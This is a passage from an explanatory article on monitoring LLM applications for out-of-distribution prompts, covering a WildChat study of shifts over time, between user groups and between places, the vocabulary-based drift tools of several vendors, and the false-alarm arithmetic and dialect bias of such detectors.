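In each of these 192 settings, they drew 1,000 prompts from either side and measured how similar the two samples were. One measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It finds what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in one sample also occur in the other, then combines the four shares into one number. Another, MAUVE, compares embeddings and is close to 1 when the two samples match. Seegmiller and Preum also calculated both measures for 72 pairs of random samples. The averages, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

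| Samples compared | Word-sequence overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.01) |
| Different periods | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.54 (0.17) |
| Different user groups | 0.49 (0.24) | 0.61 (0.19) |
| Different places | 0.16 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.11) |

Word overlap clearly detected shifts over time and between places. If the values are roughly normally distributed, two samples from different periods overlap less than two random samples about 96% of the time, and two samples from different places do so about 95% of the time. For samples from different user groups, the figure is only 62%, while MAUVE would rank those pairs as less similar than random pairs about 97% of the time.

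Perplexity under the fine-tuned models barely changed. It was 0.009 for random samples, 0.010 over time, 0.008 between user groups and 0.019 between places, though the last figure had a standard deviation of 0.02. The paper's scale must differ from the usual one, because perplexity is never below 1. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that a model pretrained on vast amounts of text assigns low perplexity to most prompts.

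This is some evidence that word statistics can reveal a shift in a batch of prompts, but it is indirect because BLEU isn't an OOV rate. When customers in the earlier example switched to "freeze my account" and "close my card", word counts could not detect the change, but every three-word sequence was new, so BLEU would drop. New phrases made of old words may therefore account for much of the drop in WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum also compared whole samples and didn't try to flag individual prompts.

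The researchers read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. Heavy users often reused a template, inserting a different message each time, and these prompts most resemble log lines. Prompts from different places showed signs of second-language English and of mixing languages. One from Paris was entirely in French, although the sample was supposed to contain only English, so language may explain part of the very low overlap between places.

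### Whether shifted prompts got worse answers

To test the effect on answers, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of WildChat prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. Each of the 81 resulting models was trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. In every setting, the researchers compared a model trained on shifted prompts with one trained on prompts from the same source as the test. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

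| Shift | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Word overlap would have predicted these losses poorly. Of the three shifts, the one between user groups had the most similar prompts by both BLEU and MAUVE, yet the shifted models lost about twice as often there as they did under the shift over time.

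Part of this contrast comes from the design. In the time settings, the competing model trained on all months up to and including the test month, so the two models' training data came largely from the same period. When month 7 was the test month, only about an eighth of the competing model's training prompts would have come from that month. In the other settings, all of its training prompts came from the group or place being tested.

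Even so, 87% against 2% is a surprisingly large gap for two models that started out identical and were then trained on data from the same website. Repeated templates could explain some of it, since a competitor trained on the same user group may have been given near copies of the test prompts during training. The study doesn't report how often one model beats another when both are trained on random samples, so we can't tell how much of the loss is due to the shift.

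The results are more convincing within a single kind of shift. As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, the samples tended to differ more and the loss rate tended to rise. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on the relatively similar prompts from California, while the average for all pairs of places was 88%.

The judge picked the better of two answers, and both could be correct or both wrong, so losing a comparison also doesn't mean that an answer was wrong. The shift here is relative to a small set of fine-tuning prompts, so the results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages. If the bank instead rents a large general model, that model has probably already seen many ways of asking about a lost card.

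### What monitoring tools count

Several commercial and open-source tools already count unknown words in production. Evidently AI, which makes one of them, calls the share of words outside a defined vocabulary a good "crude" measure of data quality. It gives the examples of users who switch to another language, talk to a chatbot in Python code or fill a form with "ggg". It suggests deriving the expected share from production data known to be good. The sample code in its *Text descriptors parameters* applies the measure to a column of questions. When the tool detects drift, it lists the words that best distinguish the new texts from the old, which would help the bank notice that "job" has become more common.

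H2O.ai's *Text column feature monitoring* describes a tool that takes the 100 most common words in the training data as its vocabulary and calculates an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate for incoming text. Its sample query labels a rate of 20% "medium", 40% "high", 60% "critical" and 80% "severe".

These labels make little sense for free text. The 100 most common words make up roughly half of ordinary English, so an unchanged stream of messages could have an OOV rate of about 50% and count as "high". If the tool instead calculates the rate over distinct words, the problem is worse, because it keeps up to 1,000 distinct words from incoming text and at most 100 of them can be in its vocabulary.

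Comparing the rate with its own recent values is more sensible, and the documentation has a query for this too. The query flags a period whose OOV rate exceeds the average of the last seven periods by more than two standard deviations. But those seven include the period being tested, so a spike raises the average and standard deviation it is compared with. The new rate must be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean of the other six periods to trigger the flag. No spike, however large, can trigger it during the first five periods. A lasting jump to a new level can trigger it only in the first period of the jump, because two equally high values out of seven never reach the threshold. Leaving the current period out of the calculation would fix this.

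Deepchecks' *Unknown Tokens* check detects words that a tokeniser can't represent. On a set of tweets, it found many emojis and some Korean words with BERT's tokeniser, but nothing with GPT-2's byte-based one. Any dataset would meet the example's limit of 0.5% unknown words with a byte-based tokeniser, so passing the check doesn't show that a dataset has few unfamiliar words.

Tools like these are often published without formal evaluation. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an evaluation done offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had one done in live production.

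### Accounts from live systems

No published study appears to have run an OOV count, an OOV rate or a rarity score on live prompts and measured how many of the flagged prompts were out-of-distribution. The closest accounts describe other detectors, which judge whole batches of inputs.

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, monitored the search bar of an online design platform. They clustered 500,000 past queries by their embeddings, then checked each day whether new queries fell into the clusters in the usual proportions. Over two and a half months and 1.3 million queries, the system detected one lasting shift, which began in the fifth week. Most of it came from a single cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. A change in how the company's software processed these queries had caused the shift.

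The OOV rate would probably also have risen if the change let more of these queries through, since nearly every word in them would be unseen. But the example also shows that an alarm may have little to do with user behavior, since nothing suggests that people had started searching for different things.

Gupta and colleagues also compared how well embeddings and weighted word counts detected shifts in three public text collections. They created the shifts by changing the mix of topics or groups, or by using reviews from later years. The word counts, limited to 300 terms, responded well to some shifts and badly to others, while three of the five embedding models did well throughout. Word counts were more useful for explaining an alarm, because customers of the monitoring service wanted to know what had changed and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words quickly showed them.

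Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a much larger system at Microsoft, in office software with hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent the developers from reading prompts, so a language model inside the protected environment describes each prompt in 17 categories, such as intent, tone and subject. Software adds the language, the length in words and characters, and the types of any attached files. Only these 21 descriptors leave the environment, and none of them measures vocabulary.

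The system showed that a hand-made set of test prompts for creating Excel files barely resembled real use. The set scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match, while synthetic prompts designed to match the traffic scored 0.92. Microsoft's Excel assistant also did worse on the realistic prompts, where its average accuracy rating was 3.71 out of 5, down from 4.29. Monitoring a whole stream of prompts can therefore be valuable even if it never flags individual ones.

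For single prompts, the descriptors predicted user ratings very weakly. Levit and colleagues tested each of the 21 descriptors on 5,293 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Seven gave a stable signal, including sentiment, intent and length in words. If the reported gains are averages per interaction, the best descriptor removed only about 2.5% of the uncertainty about the rating. A language model produced these descriptors from the whole prompt, so a score based only on word frequencies is unlikely to do much better.

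In their work, a language model that had to tell real prompts from synthetic ones recognised the real ones by their typing errors, mixed languages and unstated context. A synthetic corpus will lack many of these misspellings and foreign words, so a detector that uses it as a reference would flag real customers' prompts that contain them as out-of-distribution.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose that 1% of the bank's prompts are OOD, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 10%. Of 10,000 prompts, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 90 of these. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary prompts. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if a share p of prompts is OOD, the detector catches a share d of them, and its false alarm rate is f:

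share of flags that are right = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The next table keeps d at 90%, which is generous, because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer OOD prompts as well.

| Share of prompts that are OOD | False alarm rate 10% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Actual detectors would mostly do worse than the middle column. In the earlier test on banking requests, the largest LLaMA model caught 80% of the OOD requests at a false alarm rate of 5%. If 1% of prompts were OOD, 14% of its flags would be correct. For five-word prompts, flagging any unseen word was estimated earlier to catch 47% of OOD prompts at a false alarm rate of 18%. At the same 1% rate, fewer than 3% of those flags would be correct.

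The bank can reduce false alarms by passing the 1,080 flagged prompts to a second detector. If that detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, 81 OOD prompts and 99 ordinary ones remain, so 45% of the final flags are right. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an odd style can mislead both a word counter and a guard model. A second detector that uses embeddings is fast enough to run on every prompt, so the word counter may not be needed as a first filter. A first filter makes more sense when the second check is expensive, such as review by a large language model or a member of staff.

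The same arithmetic makes a live test slow work. Staff can estimate the share of correct flags by reading a few hundred flagged prompts. But to estimate how many OOD prompts the detector misses, they also have to read unflagged prompts. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged prompts in this example are OOD, so staff would have to read about 900 to find one. This may be partly why nobody has published such a test.

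### Who gets flagged by mistake

A word-counting detector will tend to raise more false alarms for people who write in a dialect or a second language, specialists who use technical terms, and anyone who mentions an unusual name. The customer who lost "ma caird" is one example. Another is an exporter who asks about forfaiting, a way of selling unpaid foreign invoices, which is a banking question even if no earlier customer used the word.

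The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that English dialects account for some of the differences between places. Their reading of sample prompts supports that explanation, but they didn't measure how much of the difference is due to dialect. Neither they nor Levit and colleagues report false alarm rates by user group. Tokenisers add a separate bias against some languages, which affects detectors that count short tokens.

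A detector's false alarm rate can be much higher for some users than its average suggests. Suppose that 5% of the bank's customers write in dialect and that the detector flags 40% of their ordinary messages, compared with 8.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 10%, because 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.084 ≈ 0.10, but a fifth of all false alarms come from that 5% of customers. If messages are independent, about 92% of dialect writers would have at least one false alarm after five ordinary messages, compared with 36% of other customers.

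The bank should therefore measure the false alarm rate separately for each group it can identify. It may not know who speaks a dialect, but it can usually compare the rate across languages, across regions, and between new and long-standing customers, much as Seegmiller and Preum did. Few operators seem to do this. Naveed and colleagues found that checks on subgroups received less attention than most other ways of detecting problems.

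If the bank wants to find prompts that the model handles badly, flagging "lost ma caird" could be right, because the fine-tuned models in the WildChat study did much worse for users from other places. But it would be better to add such prompts to the model's training data than to refuse to answer them, which would punish customers for a weakness in the model.

### What to do with a flag

With 8% of flags correct, automatic refusal rejects 11 ordinary prompts for every OOD prompt it stops. This is worthwhile only if answering an OOD prompt does, on average, more than 11 times as much harm as refusing an ordinary one. Because models answer many OOD prompts well, the harm from a wrong answer has to be greater still. A wrong answer about combining a blood thinner with a painkiller might be harmful enough, but bad career advice from a bank's assistant probably wouldn't be.

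Human review avoids the refusals but takes time. At one minute each, reviewing 1,080 flagged prompts out of every 10,000 takes 18 hours, and most of them are harmless. Naveed and colleagues list alert fatigue as a common problem, in which engineers learn to ignore alarms because thresholds are badly set. They also attribute it to single faults that set off many separate alerts, a problem that no threshold can fix.

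Word counts have an advantage over embedding detectors because an operator can group the flags by the word that caused them. After the launch of a product called Quillsaver, for example, reviewers would see one entry with the new name and the number of messages that contain it, instead of hundreds of separate alerts. They could stop all of those alerts by adding the name to the list of known words, whereas an embedding detector has no equally simple list to edit.

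*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a similar feedback loop for a detector that compares the prompts sent to AI agents with examples of wanted and unwanted tasks. The system logs each alert with the prompt that caused it, and users mark the alert as right or wrong. Prompts from false alarms become new examples of wanted tasks, and those from correct alerts become new examples of unwanted tasks. The system tests the old and new sets before adopting the new examples. Such a test would be even more important for a word-counting detector, because the OOV count is very sensitive to contamination of the reference corpus.

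Logging is the least intrusive response, and it is enough for a monthly report. However, the words that explain a flag are often names, which are also the most likely to identify a customer. H2O.ai's tool stores mainly counts and summary statistics rather than full messages, and Microsoft's stores only the descriptors. The bank could store an unseen word only after several customers have used it. That would keep "Quillsaver" in the log and leave out most surnames, but it would also leave out "apixaban" if only one customer asked about it.
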